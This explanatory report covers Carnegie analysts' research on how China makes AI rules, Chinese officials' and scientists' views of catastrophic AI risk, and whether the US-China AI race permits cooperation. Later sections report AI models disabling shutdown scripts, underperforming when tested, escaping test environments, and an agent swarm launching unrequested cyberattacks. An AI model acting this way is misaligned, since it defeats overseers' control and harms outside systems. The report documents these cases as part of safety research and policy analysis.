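# Carnegie's China analysts on US-China AI dialogue and the risks of an AI race

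## Who are Carnegie's China AI analysts, and how do they study Chinese policy?

The United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence, and each government sees it as central to their rivalry. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, study how China governs AI and whether the two countries can reduce its dangers while they compete. Carnegie's China AI Initiative publishes this research and brings American and Chinese experts together for talks.

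Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer direct the project. Sheehan, a senior fellow, reads and speaks Mandarin and lived and worked in China from 2010 to 2016, including time as a correspondent, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Matt Sheehan* page. Singer, a fellow, works on the governance of advanced AI and convenes unofficial talks between American and Chinese specialists. He therefore has first-hand experience of the kind of meeting he recommends, as well as a stake in it.

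Sophie Zhuang, who wrote with Sheehan about Chinese reactions to calls for an AI slowdown, is a research assistant at Carnegie, but some other co-authors work elsewhere. Singer wrote *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) with Karson Elmgren, an outside researcher, and Oliver Guest of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Christina Knight wrote *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026) with Singer for the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. A 2025 podcast, *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025), introduced her as the head of machine-learning safety and evaluations at the company Scale AI and a former adviser at the US AI Safety Institute. Carnegie takes no institutional positions on public policy, so the views in each piece are its writers'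 own.

Several terms recur in their work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to match or exceed people at most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Extreme risks are dangers that could cause mass harm across borders, such as loss of human control over AI. Knight and Singer give the examples of a pathogen developed with AI's help and an autonomous cyberattack on a power grid. Export controls are the US rules, in force since October 2022, that restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and related technology to China. Track I talks are official talks between governments, and Track II talks are unofficial talks between experts, such as the dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since October 2019.

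### Working backward from the rules

The analysts rely on Chinese-language documents, fieldwork and interviews. For their paper on China's counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes, Singer and colleagues conducted dozens of interviews and surveyed hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents.

In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) complained that foreigners tended either to dismiss Chinese rules as meaningless, because the party can ignore them, or to use them as a political prop. He proposed to "reverse engineer" them instead. He breaks the finished text of a regulation into its terms, concepts and requirements, then looks for the origin of each. If a phrase is unusual, he can search state media for its first appearances and see what people were worried about at the time.

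From this he built a model he calls the policy funnel, which has four layers:

- Events in the real world, such as a new technology or business model, create a problem and limit what regulators can do about it.
- Communist Party ideology and the worldview of Xi Jinping, China's president and party leader, define what the problem is.
- In the "world of ideas", scholars, think tanks, journalists and companies argue over remedies.
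- Party and state agencies write the rule.

Sheehan warns that proposals "pinball" between the layers rather than moving through them in strict order. Most of the activity on AI so far has taken place in the last two layers.

### One regulation, step by step

In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) applied the model to China's 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms, which decide which posts, videos or products a user sees. The trouble began with Toutiao, a news app from ByteDance, which later created TikTok. By 2016 it was China's most popular news app. That December, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that the app simply matched readers with whatever interested them and needed no editor-in-chief.

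The party could not accept this because since 1949 it had been able to hold a person responsible for the decision to feature a story, and Toutiao had handed that decision to an algorithm. The *People's Daily*, the party's flagship newspaper, ran an editorial that same month on the need for editors-in-chief in an age of algorithms, and in September 2017 its website published three articles attacking recommendation algorithms in three days. In April 2018 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, punished Toutiao by ordering app stores to block downloads of it for three weeks.

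The CAC still had no proper rule, and it knew more about censorship than about machine learning. In early 2019 it asked an industry alliance to set up a technical committee, which held workshops with academics and platform companies and drafted technical requirements. Chinese sociologists, meanwhile, had spent years surveying food-delivery riders. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* drew on their research for a long exposé of how the two dominant delivery companies' algorithms set delivery times so tight that riders ran red lights, sometimes with fatal results. The article went viral, and state media joined the criticism. Advisers who helped draft the regulation later told Sheehan that this outcry was the reason the regulation protects workers scheduled by algorithms.

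In December 2020 the party's Central Committee put recommendation algorithms on a list of legal problems for the next five years, and serious drafting began. Most of it took place in private, but Sheehan could reconstruct the sequence. The CAC may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation, and it asks some of them to write parts of the text. The draft circulates among the CAC's bureaus, then among other ministries. The CAC publishes it for comment, revises it and sends it to the ministries again. For the algorithm rules, the CAC issued the draft alone in August 2021, and three other agencies signed the final version with it on 31 December. One of them was the market regulator, and the final version added a clause against monopolistic use of algorithms. Sheehan infers that the regulator required the clause in exchange for signing.

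The final regulation, in force from March 2022, requires platforms to manually adjust lists of trending topics to suit official values. It also lets users turn off recommendations, bans unreasonable price discrimination and protects delivery riders' pay and rest. The origins of these provisions explain the seemingly odd mixture.

### From a registry to a testing regime

The regulation also created the algorithm registry, its most important provision. Companies whose algorithms could sway public opinion had to file basic information within ten days of starting a service, along with a self-assessment of the algorithm's *anquan*, a Chinese word that can mean safety or security. One expert the CAC consulted had pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use. China's registry covers private companies, and the state sees far more of each filing than the public does.

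After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the registry became close to a licensing system, because regulators began to withhold acceptance until a model satisfied them. A draft standard from October 2023 set thresholds of less than 4 percent objectionable content in each training dataset and acceptable answers to more than 90 percent of sensitive prompts, on topics including politics and race. These tests mainly covered the content of a model's answers and did not check whether it could help someone build a weapon.

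China developed labelling rules in parallel. A 2022 regulation on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated text, images, audio and video, required a digital watermark on the output and a conspicuous label where it might mislead people. The term came from the technology company Tencent, whose researchers promoted it as a neutral alternative to "deepfakes". Newer measures require both visible notices and metadata inside the file. They took effect on 1 September 2025, along with a national standard setting out the technical details. In the essay *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) urges each country to make its own AI safer while the two exchange information. He judges China's AI rules as a whole to be the most extensive and detailed in the world, and thinks they did not dramatically slow Chinese innovation.

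### What the model can show, and where it goes dark

If regulators rely this heavily on outside experts, those experts' opinions are early evidence about future rules. Singer and colleagues describe academics in China as main channels for policy ideas who often also advise senior party leaders. This is why the analysts pay attention when Chinese scientists warn about advanced AI. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) already saw safety becoming a higher priority for Beijing.

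The clearest case of scholars changing a rule is China's 2023 generative AI regulation. The April draft required companies to ensure that their training data was true and accurate, which is nearly impossible for a model trained on millions of websites. Scholars held roundtables and published specific amendments, many of which were adopted in the final version in July. But Baidu, one of the largest Chinese AI companies, was lobbying for similar changes, and the government badly wanted growth that year, so it may already have been inclined to make them.

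The method is also biased toward ideas that succeeded, because it starts with existing regulations. Proposals dropped inside a ministry are much harder to trace, so the case studies can't show how often an expert's advice becomes law. The model has a mixed record as a forecasting tool. In 2023 Sheehan expected a draft of a comprehensive national AI law that year or the next, but China put the law off and kept amending its existing rules.

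The model shows least about Xi himself. Sheehan concluded that Xi sets the "direction of travel" and serves as a final backstop, without managing AI rules in detail. The evidence is mostly a lack of signs that he was more involved. State media had not described him as directing the regulations, and the regulations lacked the uncompromising character of policies he is known to have driven. When Xi does take an interest, he can dictate the outcome, as he did with the Covid lockdowns and the cancelled share sale of Ant Group, an affiliate of the technology company Alibaba. Sheehan adds that the room for debate shrinks as a subject becomes politically sensitive, and recommendation algorithms were never that sensitive. If Xi came to see frontier AI as a matter of national survival, outsiders would learn much less from published arguments among his advisers.

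### Control and growth

While the funnel describes how a rule gets its contents, *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) examines why Beijing is strict in one year and lenient in another. Singer and Sheehan argue that Chinese leaders alternate between favouring growth and favouring control. They loosen the rules when they think their technology is behind and the economy needs help, and reassert control when they feel strong. Singer and Sheehan divide the years since 2017 into four periods.

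| Period | How leaders saw China's technology | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Go Era, 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Steady growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| Crackdown Era, 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the US in key areas, perhaps ahead | Rebound to 8.4% growth in 2021 | Fines and investigations of technology companies; first binding algorithm rules |
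| Catch-Up Era, late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT and US chip controls | 3.1% growth in 2022; youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softer generative AI rules; national AI law delayed |
| Crossroads Era, from early 2025 | Back at the frontier, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model | Weak | Unsettled |

The science ministry led in the first period and the CAC in the second. In the third, the CAC had to share influence with the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, which was the second of seven bodies to sign the generative AI regulation.

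Singer and Sheehan say that China's technological confidence and economic strength moved together until 2025, when DeepSeek succeeded despite a weak economy and the two diverged for the first time. The Go-Go Era fits this pattern only loosely, because growth was healthy while leaders still believed China was behind. The theory is also based on little more than one full cycle.

The rules since then partly test it. Even before the labelling measures took effect, there were signs of tighter control, with reports that provincial officials were screening DeepSeek's potential investors and that some of its staff had surrendered their passports. In the last days of 2025, the CAC proposed rules for "anthropomorphic" AI, meaning companions and chatbots that engage users emotionally. Singer and Sheehan (2026) examined the draft in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About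 Them*. It would require a human to take over a conversation if a user clearly raised self-harm, and companies would need each user's separate consent before training models on their chats. Singer and Sheehan thought the speed of China's technical progress had "likely emboldened regulators somewhat", but they doubted that the CAC would impose such demands on every chatbot and saw the consent clause as a likely candidate for softening.

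The final rules came in April 2026. The news service MLex, in *China issues rules for companionship AI with tiered oversight*, described a "prudent and inclusive" framework with tiered supervision, which sounds more like the Catch-Up Era than the crackdown. But when the rules took effect on 15 July, ByteDance and Alibaba shut down the functions in their main chatbots that let users create their own AI characters, and Tencent had removed its equivalent in June, according to Dao Insights' *Chatbot breakup*. An article at Just Security noted that the rules cover adults as well as minors, and that one industry estimate put the market at 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in 2025.

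New restrictions followed renewed confidence, as the theory predicts, but officials also held back somewhat, as it predicts when the economy is weak. Because the theory can explain both results, they don't test it well. The funnel explains the companion rules better. Chinese policy circles had been discussing an American lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, and in September 2025 a standards body listed emotional dependence among the risks of AI. The CAC then drafted a rule, while a legal scholar who helps write the standards proposed a definition of "emotional interaction". None of these steps required Beijing to feel strong. An economic recovery would be a better test of the cycle theory, because Singer and Sheehan expect controls to tighten if one comes.

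## How worried are Chinese scientists and officials about advanced AI?

Several of China's most senior computer scientists think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or escape human control. Since 2021 their language has spread into ministry papers, party documents and Xi's speeches, but Beijing's binding rules still deal mostly with politically sensitive content. It is harder to establish how far the leadership shares these fears. Sheehan set out the evidence in his August 2024 article on China's changing views.

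### From a scientist's paper to a party decision

Wen Gao, who directs a major AI laboratory and is a dean at Peking University, co-wrote a 2021 paper on the risks of AGI. The paper describes an "intelligence explosion", in which a system keeps improving itself until it far surpasses human thinking. Gao and his co-authors argued that without countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Western researchers had made the same argument for years, but Sheehan thought the paper notable because Gao sat on high-level government advisory bodies and was then the only scientist to have led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the party's senior leadership body.

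The paper was weak as a research plan. Logogram's newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes it as meandering. The paper recommends evolutionary algorithms as a way to give AGI human values, but a paragraph later it calls this extremely difficult and concludes that only a simulation of the whole brain would work. Gao also didn't think the danger was close, and described AGI as a distant possibility at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024.

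Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University was far more urgent. Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Xi has sent him a public letter of praise. In October 2023 he joined two Western winners, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, in a paper warning that unchecked AI could lead to mass deaths and even human extinction. They asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Yao also helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose Chinese and Western participants met in Beijing in March 2024 and recommended red lines for developers. According to Singer and colleagues, he told the audience at the Shanghai conference that July that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated".

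Although Yao's own opinion is clear, his influence on the leadership is uncertain. When Colville (2024) asked in *How China Thinks About AI Safety* what top leaders understood about AI, Sheehan replied that "we don't really know" and could only infer it from the people they listened to.

Logogram considers it unlikely that such warnings are a performance for foreigners, because the three scientists in the essay mostly spoke in Chinese, to Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted their remarks abroad. Some experts may take up the subject to look far-sighted, and their institutions don't always follow their advice. Huang Tiejun, a co-author of the 2021 paper, has called for as much investment in responding to risks as in development, yet the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which he chairs, has produced little safety research.

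Official documents began to echo the scientists in September 2021, when an expert committee at the Ministry of Science and Technology published six ethical norms for AI. One norm was to "ensure that AI is always under human control", which is also a main aim of AI safety research. The norms were not legally binding and came from a single ministry, but Xi gave the phrase more authority in October 2023 when he introduced a Global AI Governance Initiative that repeated it almost word for word.

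A few weeks later, a Chinese vice minister attended Britain's AI Safety Summit, and China signed the Bletchley Declaration with twenty-eight other parties, including the United States. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". But the declaration placed no new requirements on the signatories, and Chinese officials had often worried about being excluded from international rule-making. Sheehan thought China might have signed only to avoid that exclusion.

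The party's own statement carried more political weight. In July 2024 its Third Plenum, a meeting of top leaders held about every five years to set economic and social policy, called for China to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence".

### What *anquan* meant in the plenum decision

The word for safety in that sentence is *anquan*. In Chinese discussions of AI, it can mean protecting a model from hackers, keeping its answers politically acceptable, or preventing a disaster. The *anquan* self-assessments for the CAC's algorithm registry, for example, served to stop the spread of prohibited content. Sheehan writes "safety/security" when he can't tell which meaning applies.

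Sheehan interpreted the plenum's clause by its place in the document. It is in a section on national security, in a subsection on "public security governance" that also covers disaster prevention and relief. The clause comes after items on food and drug safety and the monitoring of biological hazards, and immediately after a call to strengthen cybersecurity. Sheehan concluded that the party leaders had in mind large-scale threats to public safety, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics. They dealt with AI-generated content briefly in a separate section, so he was confident that the clause did not concern chatbots' political answers.

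The argument gives stronger grounds for ruling out content control than for identifying the threat the subsection addresses. An AI-assisted cyberattack would fit the subsection as well as a loss of human control would. Later official commentary didn't settle which threat was meant. The party's explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and "norms of international relations". A *People's Daily* article did call for research into "frontier safety technology", but according to Singer and colleagues its author was a provincial official from Jiangsu.

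Chinese leaders have since become more explicit. In April 2025 the Politburo held its second study session on AI, and the official summary referred to "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of monitoring, warning and emergency response. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi named a risk that the plenum had not, saying countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". That quotation appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American advocacy group that wants governments to coordinate on AI. MIRI picked statements that support its case, so the memo can't show how much weight Xi gives this danger relative to economic growth.

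### A safety institute that does not test models

In 2024, Sheehan wrote that an especially strong sign of official concern would be a Chinese counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had announced in 2023. China launched one, CnAISDA, in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues published the first comprehensive study of it.

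They found a coalition of existing institutions centred on Tsinghua University. Other members include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and research bodies under the industry ministry. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai had been competing to become the national institute, and forming a network meant the government did not have to choose between them. Its experts include Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who has warned the UN Security Council about extinction. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, presented the coalition to the world, although its website did not list her.

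CnAISDA mainly represents China in discussions with foreign institutes, and it also advises the government. Singer and colleagues saw few signs that it would test models or regulate developers. It appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas Britain's institute had £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees. Fu said the network had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not determine which agency had provided it. The website was only in English, and the network's name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

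The sign Sheehan described did appear, but without the testing that was central to the British and American institutes. Singer and colleagues believe the experts' fear of catastrophe is genuine. They think the government backs the network mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions, and they expect the network to matter most by raising its members' standing within China.

Some of those members do test models. Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote a risk management framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, as Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* notes. In July 2025 the laboratory published tests of 18 models in seven areas:

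- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- strategic deception
- self-replication
- uncontrolled AI research
- collusion between AI systems

It reported that no model had crossed a red line, the point at which development or release should stop, but that most had reached the intermediate "yellow" zone for persuasion. Concordia launched a second version of its separate monitoring platform in July 2026. The next month its newsletter, AI Safety in China (2026), reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

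Other Chinese testing is harder to judge. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry, has a safety benchmark with topics such as "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity". But according to the newsletter ChinAI, the benchmark's May 2025 update gave results only for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

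### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework, a technical document that regulators revise every year, is the fullest official account of these dangers. Sheehan and Singer (2025) analysed version 2.0 in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. Two organisations under the CAC issued that version in September 2025: TC260, which writes many of China's technical standards for AI, and the national computer emergency response centre. Research institutes, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, contributed.

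Version 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks. Its drafters gave more space than before to open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, and warned that criminals could use them to train "malicious models". Sheehan and Singer found the proposed response unsatisfying because it only called for better assessment of open-source risks. The drafters also predicted a significant fall in demand for traditional labour. They warned that terrorists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposed keeping sensitive material on these weapons out of training data. They recommended that people keep the final say over decisions and have "circuit breakers" for extreme situations, to guard against loss of control.

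The drafters grade each risk by how intelligent the system is, what people use it for, and how widely they use it. They expect each industry's regulators to adapt this rather abstract scheme. Ten days after publication, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal grading standard.

No company has to follow the framework, but it may indicate which rules are coming. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and those on labelling AI-generated content had taken effect by the time version 2.0 appeared. Sheehan and Singer concluded that the framework was written mainly for a domestic audience, not as diplomacy, even though TC260 issued an English translation. The CAC had released it at China's annual cybersecurity week rather than waiting a week for the UN General Assembly. The domestic focus makes it more likely that the text reflects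 what Chinese experts actually think.

Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The biggest change is its attention to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, or deliberately did worse when they detected a test. It adds that other models broke out of test environments and attacked real systems outside. It describes AI as beginning to improve itself recursively, and calls for vigilance about whether its speed and direction will escape human control. Gao had raised this concern in an academic paper five years earlier, and it now appears in a document written under the CAC's guidance.

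The new version also has sections on robots and AI-driven cyberattacks, and an appendix on managing the risks of agents. It keeps the same three grading factors but puts more emphasis on matching controls to the level of risk. The framework remains voluntary, but Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed by state television, expects regulators to use it as a benchmark, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). An official at a CAC technical centre admitted to gaps in testing. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quotes him as saying that China urgently needs regular professional checks for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards.

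In the same text, TC260 calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" and lists other countries' export controls as a supply-chain risk. *Anquan* therefore still covers both models resisting shutdown and foreign governments refusing to sell chips.

Some observers doubt that the experts behind such documents have much power. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that a lively academic debate seems to have had limited influence on policy, and that the CAC is in no hurry to write new binding rules on AI. The CAC has since regulated AI companions, but those rules deal with emotional harm and personal data.

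### Whose idea of safety?

The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, argues that analysts at Carnegie and elsewhere overstate how much agreement exists. Its researcher Alex Colville focuses on a pledge that seventeen Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed in December 2024. An industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry organised the pledge as a domestic version of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which developers promise to set risk thresholds that trigger protective measures. Singer saw the pledge as a sign of "a surprising consensus" on safeguards between leading American and Chinese developers.

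Colville compared the pledge with a generative AI standard that the CAC released in March 2025. The standard requires companies to protect against 31 risks, the first of which is violations of "core socialist values", and to keep at least 2,000 test questions that they update every month. In one set of sample questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standard, advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the pledge's seventeen signatories contributed to the standard, so Colville thinks it probably shows what they meant by "safety".

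He also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from DeepSeek and the Beijing company Zhipu named none and praised the government's efforts instead. Alibaba's model suggested some, along with government-sponsored initiatives.

The objection is strongest against the pledge, because a promise to test for *anquan* can mean testing for censorship. It is weaker against the plenum decision and the frameworks, where loss of control and weapons appear separately from content. Companies can also care about both censorship and these other risks, and the chatbots' answers don't show how their makers handle biological weapons.

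In 2024 Sheehan told Colville that China and the West had long meant "fundamentally different things" by safety, but that their scientists might now mean the same thing in an "emerging area." Sheehan and Singer accept that content control has driven China's binding AI rules and expect it to remain the party's main concern. Sheehan also notes that Chinese advisers often repeat an old party phrase: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Officials who believe this can see slowing AI down as dangerous.

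### Misinformation and jobs

Even specialists who advise Chinese regulators and companies seem to worry more about misinformation and employment than about catastrophic risk. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan describes asking about a dozen of them to rank AI risks by how much they worried about each over the next decade. In early 2024 they ranked employment sixth out of seven. In early 2026 it came second, almost level with misinformation and far ahead of every other option, including catastrophic risk. Sheehan calls the exercise "very unscientific". The group was tiny and not randomly chosen, and people may not have ranked the risks as they privately saw them.

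He still trusts the result on jobs because it matches what he sees elsewhere. Several policy specialists separately told him that officials' thinking changed after the summer of 2024. That summer, a taxi company in Wuhan accused technology firms of using robotaxis to take drivers' livelihoods, and the complaint spread online. The party fears public anxiety about unemployment as well as unemployment itself.

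No comparable survey of senior officials exists, so their priorities have to be inferred from what they make compulsory. By that measure, their first priority is political content, since companies must pass the CAC's tests before launching a chatbot. Protection against job losses is still mostly a promise. The government's 2025 plan for spreading AI through the economy called for employment risk assessments, and a national standard now explains how to do them, but they are optional. In January 2026 the labour ministry promised further measures, but two months later Sheehan had seen nothing concrete. Workers have won one notable labour case, publicised by Beijing officials, in which an arbitrator ruled that a company could not dismiss someone merely because AI could do the job.

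## Does treating AI as a race with one winner rule out cooperation?

Two countries can race to build better AI and still cooperate against its dangers, unless winning is worth so much that each would race even if the other were careful. Some American officials talk as if winning were worth that much. Sheehan says that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has warned that if America loses AI to China, "it's all over". This is close to zero-sum framing, in which any gain for one country is an equal loss for the other.

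### What Carnegie's writers have said about the race

In *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, Pascal and Hwang (2019) called the arms-race framing "both wrong and counterproductive". Alexander Pascal was then a nonresident scholar at Carnegie, and Tim Hwang had led an AI ethics initiative at Harvard and MIT. They argued that it was unclear what winning would mean, because machine learning was a toolbox for everything from recognising objects to composing symphonies. They feared that the framing would make the United States and China less willing to share data and software for work on problems such as pandemics. They wanted the United States to outpace its rivals in military AI, but they also proposed official talks with China and Russia on subjects such as AI in nuclear command.

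They based their case partly on a forecast that AI would improve military systems only incrementally for the foreseeable future. That forecast is harder to defend now that AI models are powerful hacking tools.

Sheehan, by contrast, accepts that there is a race. In his July 2026 essay on making AI safer in parallel, he describes "an accelerating race" to build the most powerful systems first. He warns that if leaders know nothing about the other country's testing and guardrails, they will "assume the worst" and conclude that it is sacrificing safety for speed. He argues that talks could correct this assumption even without trust, because conversation often shows whether officials have thought seriously about a risk. He claims only that this could reduce some of the dangerous dynamics.

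In September he also told the journalist Derek Thompson that "the prisoner's dilemma dynamic is real" (Thompson 2026, *How China Thinks About AI*). In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Taken strictly, this conflicts with the July argument, because learning that a rival is careful would give neither side a reason to slow down.

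### When information would help

To see the difference, suppose two countries each choose once between developing AI carefully and racing, without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below show how well one country does, with higher numbers being better. They are hypothetical and do not come from Carnegie's work.

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 or 5 | 2 |

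The result depends on what a country gains by racing against a careful rival. If it gains 3, its best choice is to do whatever the rival does. Let *p* be the probability that the rival is careful. On average, the country gains 4*p* by being careful and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* by racing, so care is the better choice when *p* is above two-thirds.

If a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival will be careful, it will race, because racing has an expected value of 2.5 and being careful has an expected value of 2. It will do so even though it would prefer both countries to be careful. If talks convinced it that the chance was 80 percent, being careful would be worth 3.2 and racing 2.8. Sheehan hopes talks will have this effect. They can do so only if the rival is more likely to be careful than the government suspected, because a government that discovered its rival really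 was racing would have more reason to race.

If racing against a careful rival is worth 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and racing is always the better choice. Racing has an expected value of 2 + 3*p*, where *p* is the probability that the rival is careful. This is more than the 4*p* expected from being careful, whatever the value of *p*, so information about the rival's intentions doesn't change the choice.

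Cooperation can still survive if the countries play repeatedly and each would respond to a breach by racing in every later round. A country that breaks the arrangement gains 1 immediately (5 rather than 4) and loses 2 in each later round (2 rather than 4). Staying careful is better for a country that values each round at least a third as much as the one before. Each country also has to be able to detect a breach.

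In a strictly zero-sum game, any gain for one side is an equal loss for the other, so they have nothing to negotiate over. AI competition between the US and China isn't strictly zero-sum, because an engineered pathogen or an AI system outside human control could harm both countries at once.

Which game the countries are playing therefore depends on how large the winner's prize is and whether it is permanent. If one victory settled everything, there would be no later rounds in which to punish a breach. Sheehan told Thompson that he was sceptical of "decisive strategic advantage", the idea that the first country with superintelligence could disable its rival's cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep it in permanent subservience. He said nuclear security specialists found the idea very hard to support. If he is right, the countries face a repeated game, and his two statements are compatible.

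Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* adds the commercial argument that AI models are quickly becoming interchangeable commodities. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. But those models were popular partly because they were cheap, and their popularity does not show what a far more capable system could do in a war.

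### Is China racing for AGI?

Treating AI as a race with one winner also assumes that both countries have the same goal. In a 2025 interview with the Center for Humane Technology, the technology analyst Selina Xu said of China, "They aren't trying to build AGI. They're trying to make a profit." Sheehan, interviewed with her, agreed that the government was focused on applications. But he said that DeepSeek's founder did believe in AGI and seemed to think, much like OpenAI's Sam Altman, that it would depend heavily on computing power.

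Sheehan based his view of the Chinese government on where it was directing money and officials' attention. Its "AI+" programme encourages local governments to subsidise uses of AI in fields such as manufacturing and health care. US export controls limit the number of advanced chips in China. Sheehan argued that a government planning a secret AGI project would probably not tell officials all over the country to use up those chips on local projects. He acknowledged that much depended on how many chips such a project would need, and he did not rule out a hidden stockpile in a bunker in western China.

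The State Council, China's cabinet, set concrete targets for its AI+ plan in August 2025, including AI applications across 90 percent of wide areas of the economy within five years. Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, expected the plan to fall short because investors lacked money and confidence. Venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups had dropped to $4.7 billion in the second quarter of 2025, the lowest in a decade. Mobile payments had spread quickly in China in the 2010s because the technology already worked, whereas a hospital might need months or years to make an AI system reliable. Singer concluded that the United States did not need to weaken its safeguards in response, though he still considered China a serious competitor.

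Kyle Chan of Brookings takes a similar view of China's goals. On the podcast *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, he said it was hard to call the competition a race because the two countries wanted such different things from AI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the difference to industry constraints and Beijing's policy, which push Chinese developers to compete in other ways.

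In *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, a Jamestown Foundation study, Fu (2025) found that a growing number of people in China's media, universities and policy circles thought AI was overhyped. They worried about its effects on workers and about uncoordinated deployment. Some of these complaints are about how officials carry out AI policy locally, so they count against the application strategy as much as against any pursuit of AGI.

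Evidence from 2026 makes Xu's remark look out of date for the leading companies. Thompson cites a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May that showed DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was devoted to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Moonshot, another Chinese developer, also names AGI as a goal, and that other companies discuss recursive self-improvement on their earnings calls. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

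Chorzempa thinks Chinese companies see themselves as fast followers that can use American work on safety. That would weaken their incentive to do the work themselves, but it also means safety methods published in the United States could spread to China.

Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans more often imagine a sudden explosion driven by software. Each view fits its country's existing strengths, which are robotics supply chains in China and chips in the United States. Qian warns that, as a result, neither country is well placed to recognise what the other is building, which makes the kind of misjudgement Sheehan fears more likely.

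The Chinese government's published plans still focus on applications. Sheehan told Thompson that China's leaders care about AI far more than any other technology, but that they don't judge each development by whether it brings AGI closer.

### Amodei's plan and Beijing's reply

American calls for pacing tested these arguments in autumn 2026. Pacing means slowing the development of frontier models so that safety work can catch up. Thompson often heard that the United States could not slow down unless China did, and that China would not.

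In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

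He proposed three steps, which did not have to follow a strict order:

- Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made coordination difficult.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

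Companies would keep training models, but would take enough time to make them safe and let evaluators confirm it. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

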